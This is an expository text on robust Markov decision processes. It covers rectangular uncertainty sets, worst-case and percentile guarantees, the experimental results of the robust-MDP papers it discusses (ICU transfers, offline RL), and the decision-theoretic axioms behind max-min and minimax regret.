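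Suppose the machine overheats on 40% of hot steps and 10% of cool steps. It always survives a step on which it doesn't overheat, and it survives overheating with an unknown probability w between 0.5 and 0.8. Then p = 0.6 + 0.4w and q = 0.9 + 0.1w. The two actions share one factor for what happens after overheating and another for what happens without it, and differ only in the weights on those factors.

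Such sets are easy to solve if the reward does not depend on the next state. Nature then wants the expected value of the next state to be as low as possible, and for a pair (s, a) this is

Σᵢ uₛₐ(i) [ Σₛ′ wᵢ(s′) v(s′) ]

The expression in brackets does not depend on s or a, and the weights are never negative, so nature can produce the worst distribution for every state-action pair at once by minimizing each bracket. The lubricant example was similar, because poor quality was bad for every policy. If the set is also convex and closed, a stationary deterministic policy is optimal.

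But Grand-Clément and colleagues use the same argument to prove that these links don't affect policy evaluation, because a factor-matrix set gives the same result as its rectangular extension. They conclude that this undermines the practical need for non-rectangular models, which researchers had introduced to make robust policies less conservative.

That conclusion does not extend to estimation. If the machine has run hot 100 times and cool 400 times, it has overheated about 80 times, and all 80 provide information about w. An owner who estimated p and q separately would have only about half of them for each. Shared factors can therefore produce smaller uncertainty sets from the same data, and so higher guarantees, even if the final calculation treats the pairs as independent.

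The condition on rewards is essential. Suppose two actions lead to the same random outcome, determined by a single factor that gives G with unknown probability w and B otherwise. One action pays 1 if the outcome is G, and the other pays 1 if it is B. Choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 1/2, but the rectangular extension gives a worst-case value of 0. In an ordinary MDP, one could remove the rewards' dependence on the next state by replacing each reward with its expected value. Here that expected value depends on the unknown w, so the replacement would make the rewards uncertain.

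### Why only rectangular sets always work

Grand-Clément and colleagues show that rectangular sets are the only ones compatible with dynamic programming in general. They prove this for evaluating policies, and Grand-Clément gives a matching result for finding the best policy. For a closed set U, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct robust value over the convex hull of U for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if that convex hull is s-rectangular. The equation that considers only deterministic choices is correct in the same sense if and only if the convex hull is sa-rectangular.

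The proof depends on a condition called simultaneous solvability. Suppose each combination of state, action and next state is given a number, and each state's total is the sum of the expected numbers over its actions. The condition requires that, for any choice of these numbers, a single model in U minimises every state's total at once. The Bellman equation minimises separately in each state, so it relies on such a model existing.

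Suppose U is convex but not s-rectangular. Then its extension contains a model P′ outside U. A flat surface separates P′ from U, and the coefficients of that surface can serve as rewards in a one-step problem. With these rewards and a uniformly random starting state, a policy that picks actions uniformly at random does worse under P′ than under any model in U. The Bellman equation includes P′, so it gives a value below the true worst case. To extend the argument to the best policy, Grand-Clément adjusts the rewards so that this random policy is optimal.

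A similar result holds for starting distributions. Suppose there are at least two states and two actions, and the uncertainty set is closed and convex. Then, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, some policy is optimal from every starting distribution if and only if the set is s-rectangular. If the policy must also be deterministic, the set has to be sa-rectangular.

These results help settle whether the recursion works only for rectangular sets, as Iyengar thought and Shapiro disputed. Iyengar is essentially right if the recursion has to work for every possible reward function. Shapiro is right about particular problems, such as the lubricant example. Its set is not sa-rectangular, but the sa-rectangular equation still gives the correct answer because every policy has the same worst model.

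The results concern one solution method, and Grand-Clément and colleagues do not claim that other sets are impossible to solve. They mention approximation methods and algorithms for sets with a special structure, such as those defined by a norm. A planner can also bound a given policy's worst-case value. The rectangular extension gives a lower bound, and the policy's value under any single model in U gives an upper bound. For the two-stage job, the extension gives 0.06 and the model where gradient descent stopped gives 0.27. The true worst-case value is 0.18.

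## What does the worst-case number guarantee, and what does it cost?

Let ρ be the worst-case value of a policy π over an uncertainty set U. If the true transition model P* belongs to U, then

V(π, P*) ≥ ρ

because the lowest value over a set cannot exceed the value at any one of its members. The inequality holds for every policy and for sets of any shape, and a robust policy is one with the highest possible ρ. Rectangularity only makes ρ easier to compute.

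Nilim and El Ghaoui point out that with an sa-rectangular set, the guarantee also holds if the probabilities change from one step to the next, as long as they stay within their sets. Running the machine hot is therefore worth at least 4.26 even if p varies between 0.85 and 0.95 during the run.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Value is an average over many runs, so a single run can earn much less than ρ. The machine must work for six hot steps to earn the owner 4.26 in discounted rewards. At p = 0.85, it breaks before then in 56% of runs. Even at p = 0.95, where running hot has a value of 6.90, it breaks too early in 23% of runs. If one early breakdown would ruin the owner, they need a criterion that accounts for the spread of outcomes as well as their average.

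The guarantee also doesn't cover models outside the set. If p is 0.8, running hot is worth 3.57. The shortfall is limited when the true model is close to the set, because Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma bounds the difference in value between the true model and the nearest member. For p = 0.84, the value can fall at most 0.83 below the guarantee under this bound, and the actual shortfall is 0.16.

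Finally, ρ is measured in the rewards the modeller chose. In *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) had to assign rewards to outcomes such as recovery on a hospital ward and death in intensive care. They call this "a notoriously complex problem" and report that their recommended policies depend heavily on these rewards. An uncertainty set can also cover errors in the rewards, but only those the modeller thought of.

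### From a confidence level to a bound on value

When the uncertainty set is estimated from data, we can't be certain that it contains the true model. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) show in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that if the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, then the robust policy's true value is at least ρ with probability at least 1 − δ. This follows because the inequality above holds whenever the set contains the true model.

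This bound is not subject to the optimizer's curse. If the true model lies in the uncertainty set, the bounds for all policies hold at once, so the bound still holds for a policy chosen because its bound is the highest. The owner in the earlier example, who trusted an estimate of 0.9 or 0.7 when p was 0.8, expected 4.63 on average and got 3.79. With an interval of 0.1 on either side of the estimate, the owner would run cool in both cases, expect 4 and get 4.

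The confidence level has to apply to the whole transition model. If 20 state-action pairs each have an independent 95% set, all 20 sets contain the true transition probabilities only 36% of the time. The usual remedy divides the allowed failure probability δ, here 5%, by the number of pairs, so each set needs a level of 99.75%. For pairs with two possible next states, keeping the same radius then takes about 2.4 times as much data. Behzadian and colleagues use this remedy in their own algorithm but call it impractical for large numbers of states and actions.

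The probability 1 − δ can be Bayesian or frequentist. The Bayesian version starts from a prior, treats the data as fixed, and describes the remaining uncertainty about the model. The frequentist version treats the model as fixed and describes how often the procedure would succeed over repeated samples of data. It needs no prior, but Behzadian and colleagues warn that it may need an excessive amount of data to give a reasonable bound.

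### Optimising the bound directly

Someone who wants a high value with 95% confidence could look for that directly. The percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor studied in 2010, chooses a policy π and a number y to

maximise y subject to Pr[ V(π, P) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over models P drawn from the posterior distribution. Setting δ to 0.5 maximises the median value, and setting it to 0 gives the worst case over all models that the posterior allows. Delage and Mannor showed that this problem is NP-hard in general. A robust MDP with a set of confidence 1 − δ is a tractable substitute, and its ρ is never above the best possible y.

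The worst-case value over a 95% confidence region can be well below what another set with the same confidence guarantees. In the machine example, after 90 survivals in 100 hot runs, the 95% likelihood region for p ran from 0.831 to 0.949 and led the owner to run cool. But about half of the 5% chance of error comes from p being above 0.949, which would be better for the owner. By the same large-sample approximation, the set of all p above 0.844 also has 95% confidence. Over that set, running hot guarantees 4.15, so the owner runs hot.

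Behzadian and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. They define the span of a set as the difference between the highest and lowest expected next-step values that its distributions can produce. For the norm-based sets they use, ρ falls short of the best y by at most the largest span, divided by 1 − γ. ρ can therefore be close to the best y even when the sets are large, provided the distributions within each set produce similar expected next-step values.

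In their example, a process moves once to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, so the bad state has an average probability of about 5%. Most of the uncertainty is about the split between the two good states, which doesn't affect the reward. If a set weights errors in all three states equally, its worst case can use that harmless uncertainty to make the bad state more likely. At 80% confidence, this set guarantees −0.06. A set of about the same volume that weights errors in the bad state more heavily guarantees 0.16. The exact answer to the percentile problem is 0.15, so the second set loses nothing, and the extra 0.01 is presumably due to sampling or rounding.

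Their algorithm first solves the nominal problem to find which next states have unusually high or low values. It gives errors in those states more weight, then resizes the set to restore the confidence level. They tested it on five standard problems with δ = 0.05. For weighted L1 balls, the table gives the gap between the nominal model's forecast and the guarantee as a fraction of the forecast's size.

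| Problem | Bayesian, equal weights | Bayesian, optimised weights | Frequentist, equal weights | Frequentist, optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim (six states) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory management | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole balancing | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

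On average, the new weights shrink the gap between guaranteed and forecast returns by a factor of 2.8 in the Bayesian setting and 1.6 in the frequentist one. Several gaps are still so wide that the guarantee would be little help in making a decision. A policy with a poor guarantee may still earn a good return. The frequentist proof requires separate data for choosing the weights and for setting the size of the uncertainty set, but the experiments used the same data for both.

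*Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), a study of disaster relief, uses a different approximation for the percentile objective, which is called value at risk in finance. The method first selects, from a list of scenarios, the ones that the policy should withstand. It then runs robust value iteration over them, with both costs and transitions uncertain. The resulting policy does well on the percentile objective but is not necessarily optimal.

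### What robust policies gained and lost in experiments

Iyengar used random stopping problems to measure how much reward a decision maker loses by planning for the worst case. At each step, the decision maker either stops and collects a reward or pays to continue. Two problems had 100 states and ten steps, and the third had 200 states and 20 steps. For each problem, he generated a transition matrix, simulated a long path (a million steps for 100 states), and estimated the matrix from that path. He then built a relative-entropy ball around each row of the estimate.

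At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the non-robust policy under the nominal model, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differ in only a few critical states, which would explain how the worst-case value could rise so much with only a modest loss under the nominal model.

Iyengar calls these experiments "quite preliminary". The robust policy must do worse than the non-robust policy under the nominal model and better in the worst case, so only the sizes of these differences are informative. Iyengar knew the matrix that had generated the data, but he did not report how either policy performed under it, the result a decision maker would most want to know. His printed formula for the non-robust policy's worst case takes the better of stopping and continuing at every step. That would give the robust value and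 make the ratio exactly 1, so the formula is presumably a slip.

The main example in Nilim and El Ghaoui's 2005 article is an aircraft that has to find a route past storms. They report that the robust route has a much better worst-case expected travel time, even when the planner has only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty. This suggests that the benefit does not depend on setting the size of the uncertainty set exactly right.

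The intensive-care study is the closest of these experiments to a real decision. Patients whose condition suddenly worsens on a general ward often do badly, and hospitals can try to prevent this by moving high-risk patients to intensive care early. Grand-Clément and colleagues used records of 174,632 hospital stays, after exclusions, from 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. The states in their model are ten severity levels, based on a risk score that the hospitals update every six hours. A threshold policy transfers every patient at or above a given level, if a bed is free.

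They considered three uncertainty sets, all derived from 95% confidence intervals with half-widths of roughly 0.0001 to 0.001. Two are factor-matrix sets with eight shared factors. One of these uses the narrowest interval throughout, and the other uses intervals from resampled matrices. The third set lets the errors for each severity level vary independently.

In a model of a single patient, the best nominal policy transfers patients from level 6 upwards, while the robust policy starts at level 5 for all three uncertainty sets. Under the study's assumptions, the robust threshold is provably never higher than the nominal one. The uncertain probabilities describe what happens to patients who stay on the ward, whereas transferring a patient has a known value, so the robust policy intervenes more. Starting at level 5 transfers 27.1% of patients, compared with 10.2% when starting at level 6.

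Grand-Clément and colleagues then found the worst transition matrix for each threshold policy in the single-patient model and used it in a simulation of a whole hospital. For comparison, they drew 20 matrices at random from within the confidence intervals.

| Transition matrices | Change in mortality from nominal | Change in length of stay from nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 3.84% on average, 8.82% at most | 0.34% to 1.04% on average, depending on the policy |
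| Worst case, narrow factor set | 18% to 23% higher | up to 2.5% higher |
| Worst case, resampled factor set | 40% to 50% higher | up to 5% higher |
| Worst case, independent errors | 40% to 50% higher | up to 5% higher |

These percentages show how much a policy's results can differ from its forecast, not how much the robust policy improves on the nominal one. Random draws give much smaller changes because many small errors partly cancel. They are a reasonable guide to sampling error, but would not account for a common cause that makes patients at every severity level deteriorate faster.

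Each worst-case matrix minimises the reward in the single-patient model, so it is not necessarily the worst for mortality in the hospital. The matrices from the factor sets also contain probabilities outside the confidence intervals. For the level-5 policy, 5 of the 130 probabilities are outside in the narrow set and 20 in the resampled one. The rise of 18% to 23% therefore seems the more credible warning.

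Guarding against poor patient outcomes lowers the threshold, but guarding against a shortage of beds can raise it. Suppose the hospital wants average occupancy in intensive care to be at most 72%. On the nominal figures it would choose level 5, but occupancy could then reach 74.0% in the worst case over the narrow set. Level 6 keeps worst-case occupancy at 71.9%.

Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, tested robust policies in environments that differed from the nominal model but were not chosen to be the worst case. In one test, a gambler bets on coin flips until reaching $100 or losing everything. They computed policies for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, then lowered that probability. The non-robust policy's success rate fell drastically, while the optimal robust policy did consistently better. The robust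 policy also did better on a slippery grid. There, the agent moved in its intended direction 20% of the time, compared with 40% in the nominal model, and sometimes took a random action.

### How bad can a non-robust policy be?

Panaganti and Kalathil also prove that, even with just two possible models, the nominal policy's worst-case value can be below the robust policy's by c/(1 − γ), for some positive constant c and any discount factor γ close enough to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, no two policies can differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ), so the loss from ignoring uncertainty can grow with the horizon as fast as any gap between policies can.

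Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 per step forever under the nominal model and nothing under the alternative, while another earns 0.9 per step forever under both. With γ = 0.9, the nominal policy takes the first action, which is worth 10 under the nominal model but 0 under the alternative. The robust policy takes the second action, which guarantees 9 under either model but gives up 1 if the nominal model is correct.

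The theorem proves that such problems exist, but many problems are milder. With p between 0.8 and 0.9, the worst-case value of the machine's nominal policy is only 0.43 below that of the robust policy. The robust policy can also lose a lot of value under the nominal model for a small gain in the guarantee. If the safe action in the original example yields 0.01 at each step instead of 0.9, the robust policy still chooses it, giving up 9.9 under the nominal model to raise the guarantee from 0 to 0.1.

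### Is worst-case planning too conservative?

Critics of the worst-case approach have cases like the second version of the example in mind. Xu and Mannor object in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* that a worst-case policy may perform only moderately well under every possible model, and that it depends heavily on an uncertainty set which modellers often choose ad hoc. The worst-case approach also gives no extra weight to the nominal model, even though that model may be close to the truth.

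One reply is that the problem is the uncertainty set. More data shrink it, and the weighted sets of Behzadian and colleagues give a better guarantee from the same data. In the intensive-care study, the worst case for independent errors puts recovery at its lower limit and death at its upper limit for every severity level at once. The researchers think errors are unlikely to line up this way and prefer the factor sets, although under one of those, predicted mortality rises by a similar amount. So linking errors in different states does not by itself make the results less pessimistic.

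Another way to choose the set's size is by trial. Panaganti and Kalathil tried radii from 0.1 to 1.6 for their total-variation set on the slippery grid, and a radius of 1.2 won most often in the changed environment. (This distance never exceeds 1 by their definition, so they presumably used the full sum of absolute differences here, which can reach 2.) Such tuning can improve actual performance, but the resulting set has no stated probability of containing the true model.

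Neither reply meets the objection about the nominal model. Within any set, a worst-case planner treats a barely plausible model as seriously as the best estimate. Xu and Mannor therefore maximise a weighted sum:

λ × (value under the nominal model) + (1 − λ) × (worst-case value)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary planning, and λ = 0 gives robust planning. Suppose the machine's nominal p is 0.9 and the interval extends from 0.8 to 0.9. Running hot has a nominal value of 5.26 and a worst-case value of 3.57, while running cool is worth 4 in both cases. If these are the only options, running hot is the better choice when λ is above about 0.25.

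Choosing λ in advance is difficult, so Xu and Mannor compute the best policies for all values of λ and let the decision maker choose from the curve. Every policy on the curve is Pareto efficient, meaning no other policy does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. When only the rewards are uncertain, a version of linear programming computes the whole curve in one pass.

Xu and Mannor's example is a machine that becomes more expensive to run as it ages, with uncertain running costs and a known replacement cost. The nominal policy has an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The robust policy has an expected cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68. Full robustness therefore raises the expected cost by 12% and lowers the worst-case cost by 12%, and policies between the two on the trade-off curve have intermediate values of both. Xu and Mannor also drew 300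 sets of random costs. The nominal policies did best on average cost, while policies that gave more weight to robustness did better on measures that penalise large costs heavily.

The method does not extend easily to uncertain transitions, because the best policy may then depend on how the process reached its current state. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, a process first takes a left or right branch with equal probability. The right branch always leads to a final choice between a safe action worth 5 and a risky action worth 8 under the nominal model but 4 in the worst case. The left branch leads to a reward of 10 under the nominal model, and to that same choice only in the worst case.

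Suppose the two measures have equal weight. After the right branch, the risky action is better, since 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. After the left branch, the choice affects only the worst case, so the safe action is better, since 5 is more than 4. The best action in the final state therefore depends on which branch came before it. Ordinary dynamic programming assigns one value to each state, so it cannot find this policy. Pure worst-case planning with a rectangular set avoids the problem because it evaluates every choice under the same worst-case model.

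### Pessimistic planning in learned models

Researchers use the same kind of guarantee in offline reinforcement learning, where a learner has to find a policy from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out. MOReL, a method that Kidambi and colleagues introduced in 2020, counters the optimizer's curse by penalizing actions that have little data in the records.

MOReL fits several models to the records and compares their predictions. Where the predictions agree, it treats the state-action pair as known and keeps the learned probabilities. Where they disagree, it replaces the prediction with a move to a final state that carries a large penalty. It then looks for the best policy in this altered model. If the machine's owner had long records of running it cool and hardly any of running it hot, running it hot would lead to the penalty, so the owner would run it cool.

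The altered model corresponds to a robust MDP in which the uncertainty set for a known state-action pair contains a single distribution, and the set for an unknown pair contains every possible distribution, including one that leads straight to the penalty. If the learned probabilities are exact for known pairs, and the penalty is at least as bad as anything that could really follow an unknown pair, then no policy's value in the altered model exceeds its true value. Small errors in the probabilities for known pairs weaken this bound by an amount that the simulation lemma limits.

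The guarantee depends on sorting the pairs correctly. Agreement between models is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because models trained on the same records can make the same mistake. A likelihood region has an approximate confidence level based on the number of observations, but a disagreement threshold has none unless someone calibrates it separately.

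## In what sense is worst-case value a cardinal criterion?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a criterion cardinal if it is based on amounts of value, and ordinal if it uses only the order of policies. The paper describes worst-case value as cardinal, along with the simulation lemma and the predictive accuracy of learned models.

In choice theory, "cardinal" has an older and narrower meaning. A rule is ordinal if its choices stay the same under any change to the numbers that preserves their order, and cardinal if the spacing between the numbers also matters. By this definition, worst-case value is cardinal in the rewards but ordinal in the values it compares.

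### Changing the rewards

Multiplying every reward by a positive number a and then adding b changes each value V to aV + b/(1 − γ), for every policy and every transition model, so no comparison changes. The b must also be added to the rewards of a broken machine, because otherwise it would act as a bonus for keeping the machine working.

Other changes to the rewards can alter the choice even if they preserve the rewards' order. Squaring the machine's rewards leaves 1 and 0 unchanged but turns 0.4 into 0.16. Running cool is then worth 1.6 instead of 4, while running hot is still worth at least 3.57 for p between 0.8 and 0.95, so the robust policy switches from cool to hot. The spacing of the rewards matters because expected value weights the size of each reward by its probability.

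Decision analysts measure this spacing with the standard gamble, in which people choose between a sure outcome and a lottery. A reward of 0.4 for a cool step means the owner is indifferent between a cool step's earnings and a 40% chance of a hot step's earnings. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that people find it extremely difficult to state the strength of their preferences in precise numbers.

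### Changing the values

The max-min step, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, depends only on the order of the values across all policies and models. If the same continuous, strictly increasing function φ is applied to every policy's value V under every model, each policy's lowest φ(V) is φ of its lowest V. The policies therefore keep their order by worst-case value, and the robust policy stays the same.

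If we consider only the two ends of the machine's interval, p = 0.8 and p = 0.95, running hot is worth 3.57 or 6.90, and running cool is worth 4 in both cases. Replacing 3.57, 4 and 6.90 with 0, 9 and 10 preserves their order. Running cool has the higher worst case before and after, so max-min chooses it both times. But an owner who averages over the two models would switch from hot to cool. Running hot averages 5.23 with the original numbers, compared with 4 for cool, and 5 with the new ones, compared with 9.

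This freedom applies only after the values have been computed. The robust Bellman equation adds each reward to a discounted expected value, so applying φ inside the recursion would change the problem.

Max-min does require comparing values across models. Suppose the machine's supplier pays the owner 3 if p turns out to be 0.8, however the owner runs the machine. Hot is then worth 6.57 at p = 0.8 and 6.90 at p = 0.95, while cool is worth 7 and 4. Cool is still better at p = 0.8 and hot is still better at p = 0.95, by the same margins as before. But the payment changes the max-min choice from cool to hot, because the worst cases are now 6.57 for hot and 4 for cool.

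### Measuring from each model's best policy

Minimax regret removes this dependence. The regret of a policy π under a model P is the value it loses by not being the best policy for P:

regret(π, P) = [ max over π′ of V(π′, P) ] − V(π, P)

The rule chooses the policy whose largest regret over the uncertainty set is smallest. According to Regan and Boutilier, Leonard Savage first suggested the rule but did not endorse it.

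| | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of hot | 3.57 | 6.90 | 3.57 | |
| Value of cool | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| Regret of hot | 0.43 | 0 | | 0.43 |
| Regret of cool | 0 | 2.90 | | 2.90 |

Of these two policies, hot is better under minimax regret and cool is better under worst-case value. Including the values of p between 0.8 and 0.95 would not change the last two columns. If the owner can choose between the policies at random once at the start, choosing hot with probability 0.87 lowers the largest regret to 0.37. Randomizing doesn't improve the worst-case value, because cool is better than hot at p = 0.8.

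Both rules give a guarantee. Running cool guarantees a value of 4. Running hot can give less than 4, but its value is never more than 0.43 below that of the best policy for the true p.

Minimax regret is max-min applied after subtracting each model's best value from every policy's value under that model. The supplier's payment therefore doesn't affect the regrets, because it raises every value at p = 0.8 by 3, including the best. But the choice does depend on the spacing of the values. Replacing 3.57, 4 and 6.90 with 0, 9 and 10 makes the largest regret 9 for hot and 1 for cool, so the choice switches to cool.

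| Change to the values | Max-min choice | Minimax regret choice | Ranking within each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One increasing function for all models | same | may change | same |
| A different constant for each model | may change | same | same |
| A different increasing function for each model | may change | may change | same |

Only the last column matters for the ordinal criterion of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which never compares values across models. But like max-min, this criterion takes expected values as given, so it is also cardinal in the rewards. For example, the ranking of hot and cool differs between the models with p = 0.8 and p = 0.95, but squaring the rewards makes hot better under both.

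Minimax regret is also harder to compute. Regan and Boutilier study the case in which the rewards are uncertain and the transition probabilities are known. They explain that a step-by-step calculation would make nature too powerful, because it could set the rewards separately at each stage. Uncertain transitions cause a similar problem. A recursion could wrongly use p = 0.95 to value the best alternative and p = 0.8 to value the owner's policy. Running hot would then appear to have a regret of 3.33 compared with itself.

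The method instead keeps a growing list of pairs, each containing a reward function and the best policy for it. A linear program finds the policy that minimizes the maximum regret over the listed pairs. A second program searches all permitted rewards for the pair that gives this policy the most regret, and adds it to the list. The procedure stops when the search finds no pair that gives the policy more regret than those already listed. The second program is the computationally demanding step because it has a binary variable for every state-action pair.

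### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor compared such rules by listing properties that a rule might have. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation that he published again in 1954, treats the decision as a table. In a robust MDP, the table has a row for each policy, a column for each transition model, and the policy's value under that model in each cell. Max-min is the only rule that satisfies all of the following axioms:

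- Ordering: the rule ranks all policies, without cycles.
- Symmetry: the labels of the policies and models don't matter.
- Domination: a policy with a higher value under every model is better.
- Continuity: if one policy is at least as good as another throughout a converging sequence of tables, it is at least as good in the limit.
- Row adjunction: adding a policy doesn't change the order of the others.
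- Column duplication: adding a copy of a model changes nothing.
- Convexity: if two policies are equally good, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either.

The proof first shows that only a policy's best and worst values matter. Leonid Hurwicz proved this part in 1951, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version. Suppose one policy has values (0, 0, 8) under three models and another has (8, 8, 0). The first two models give each policy the same value, so one of them can be dropped. That leaves (0, 8) and (8, 0), which are equally good by symmetry. Symmetry also makes (8, 8, 0) as good as (0, 8, 8). So (0, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 8) are equally good, and by domination and continuity, so is anything between them, such as (0, 5, 8).

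Convexity then removes the best value from the criterion, leaving only the worst. The policies (0, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 0) are equally good, so a coin toss between them, which gives (0, 4, 4), must be at least as good as either. It also cannot be better than (0, 8, 8), so a best value of 4 is as good as a best value of 8. Repeating the argument lowers the best value to 2, then to 1, and by continuity to 0, without making the policy any worse.

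Milnor applied the same tests to three other rules: minimax regret, Hurwicz's rule and the equal-weights rule. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each policy's best and worst values, and the equal-weights rule takes the plain average over all models. All four rules satisfy ordering, symmetry, domination and continuity, but they differ on the other axioms. Column linearity, the second axiom in the table below, requires that adding a constant to one model's column leave the ranking unchanged.

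| Axiom | Max-min | Minimax regret | Hurwicz | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Column linearity | no | yes | no | yes |
| Column duplication | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Convexity | yes | yes | no | yes |

The supplier's payment tests column linearity. No rule can satisfy every axiom in the table together with the four shared ones, because only equal weights satisfies the shared axioms, row adjunction and column linearity, and it violates column duplication. Anyone who accepts the shared axioms and column duplication therefore has to let either payments like the supplier's or the presence of other policies affect the ranking.

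Milnor's axioms of symmetry and column duplication together describe complete ignorance about which model is true. This assumption fits a robust MDP poorly when its uncertainty set comes from data, because the data usually favour some models in the set over others, and a criterion that satisfies the axioms cannot treat those models differently.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, do not assume complete ignorance. They start from Daniel Ellsberg's experiment with two urns, each holding 100 red or black balls. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the mixture in urn B is unknown. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. People are typically indifferent between red and black within each urn, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability distribution explains this, since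 red and black in urn B would both need a probability below one half.

A set of probabilities does explain it. If the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case chance of winning is 0.4 for each bet on that urn, compared with 0.5 for urn A.

Their axioms concern preferences between acts, where an act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. Four are standard or nearly so: a complete and consistent ranking, continuity, a weak form of domination, and the requirement that not all acts be equally good. A fifth, uncertainty aversion, extends Milnor's convexity axiom to mixtures in any proportions.

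The new axiom is certainty-independence. If act f is better than act g, and both are mixed in the same proportion with a constant act, one that gives the same lottery in every state, then the mixture with f must be better than the mixture with g. The classical independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any act, which rules out a preference for hedging. For example, a half-and-half mixture of the bets on red and black in urn B gives an even chance of $100 whatever the urn contains, so someone averse to uncertainty will prefer it to either bet alone. Certainty-independence allows this preference because it only covers mixtures with constant acts, which provide no hedge.

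The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability measures such that the person ranks acts by

min over P in C of E_P[ u(act) ]

The utility function is unique up to positive scaling and a shift, so it is cardinal in the older sense. The set C is unique.

In outline, the proof sets each act's value to the utility of a constant act that the person finds equally good. Certainty-independence implies that adding the same amount of utility in every state adds that amount to the act's value, and that rescaling the utilities rescales the value. Uncertainty aversion implies that a mixture's value is at least the average of its parts' values. A function that has these properties and respects domination is the minimum of a family of linear functions, each of which is an expected value under some probability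 measure.

This result is closer to a robust MDP than Milnor's is. The states of the world are whole histories of the process, the utility is the discounted sum of rewards, and each transition model gives one probability measure over histories for a given policy. The set C has to be convex, but adding averages of these measures to make it convex doesn't lower the worst-case value. An average of two measures describes a coin toss that decides which model is true, so the policy's expected value is the average of its values under the two models and can't be below the lower one. Averaging the transition probabilities instead can lower the worst-case value.

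Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that if C contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem, their axioms imply the minimax criterion that Abraham Wald proposed in 1950. But the theorem derives C from a person's preferences, and the axioms don't require C to be a 95% confidence region or any other set built from data.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms also permit Xu and Mannor's compromise, a weighted sum of the nominal and worst-case values. If the nominal value has weight λ, the sum is the worst case over measures that give the nominal model a probability of at least λ and assign the rest to any member of the uncertainty set. An owner who runs the machine hot because of such a sum therefore satisfies the axioms, as does one who plans for p = 0.8 and runs it cool.

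### The case against each rule

*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) describes the central objection to max-min, which is that it depends only on the model with the lowest payoffs, however low those are. The objection follows from the invariance above. Since the choice stays the same when any increasing function is applied to the payoffs, no gain under a better model can be large enough to change it.

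Defenders can reply that this caution is appropriate when nobody can assign probabilities to the models and a low value would be hard to bear. They can also appeal to the axioms, but Puppe and Schlag show that these give less support than they seem to. They consider a firm whose profit in a recession is always below its profit in a boom, whatever it does. Max-min then depends only on the recession profits, but a rule that applies max-min to the boom alone also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms. Symmetry is the only axiom that compares payoffs across models, and it places no constraint on the rule if no payoff can occur in both.

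Puppe and Schlag restore the result by adding certainty-independence and assuming that the ranges of possible payoffs overlap. Ranges that only touch are not enough. In one of their examples, the first act pays 0 or 20 and the second pays 1 in both states, with no other payoffs possible. Either ranking is then consistent with all the axioms. The machine has the same structure, since running it hot pays 3.57 or 6.90 and running it cool pays 4. If those are the only possible payoffs, the owner can run it hot without violating the axioms.

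Max-min can also fail to distinguish a good policy from a useless one. In another of Puppe and Schlag's examples, a firm with a unit cost of 1 sets a whole-number price without knowing its rival's price. The single customer will pay up to 4 and buys from the cheaper firm. Prices of 1, 2, 3 and 4 all have a worst-case profit of 0, so max-min ranks them equally, although a price of 1 can never earn a profit. Minimax regret selects 3, which always earns within 0.5 of the profit from the best price.

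One repair is to discard any policy if another does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. This eliminates the price of 1, but it breaks continuity. If one policy has values (0, 4) and another has (1/n, 3), the repaired rule prefers the second for every n. In the limit, the second policy's values are (0, 3), and the rule prefers the first.

Minimax regret has a different weakness in that it violates row adjunction. Suppose a researcher who studies breakdowns offers to buy the machine, paying 7 if p is 0.8 and nothing if p is 0.95. This offer raises the best value at p = 0.8 from 4 to 7.

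| | Regret at p = 0.8 | Regret at p = 0.95 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |
| Cool | 3 | 2.90 | 3 |
| Sell | 0 | 6.90 | 6.90 |

An owner choosing among these three options now runs the machine cool instead of hot, even though the owner turns down the offer that changed the decision. Under max-min, the owner runs it cool with or without the offer. In 1954, Herman Chernoff considered this kind of reversal a very serious objection. He also complained that nobody had shown that equal differences in utility represent equal regret.

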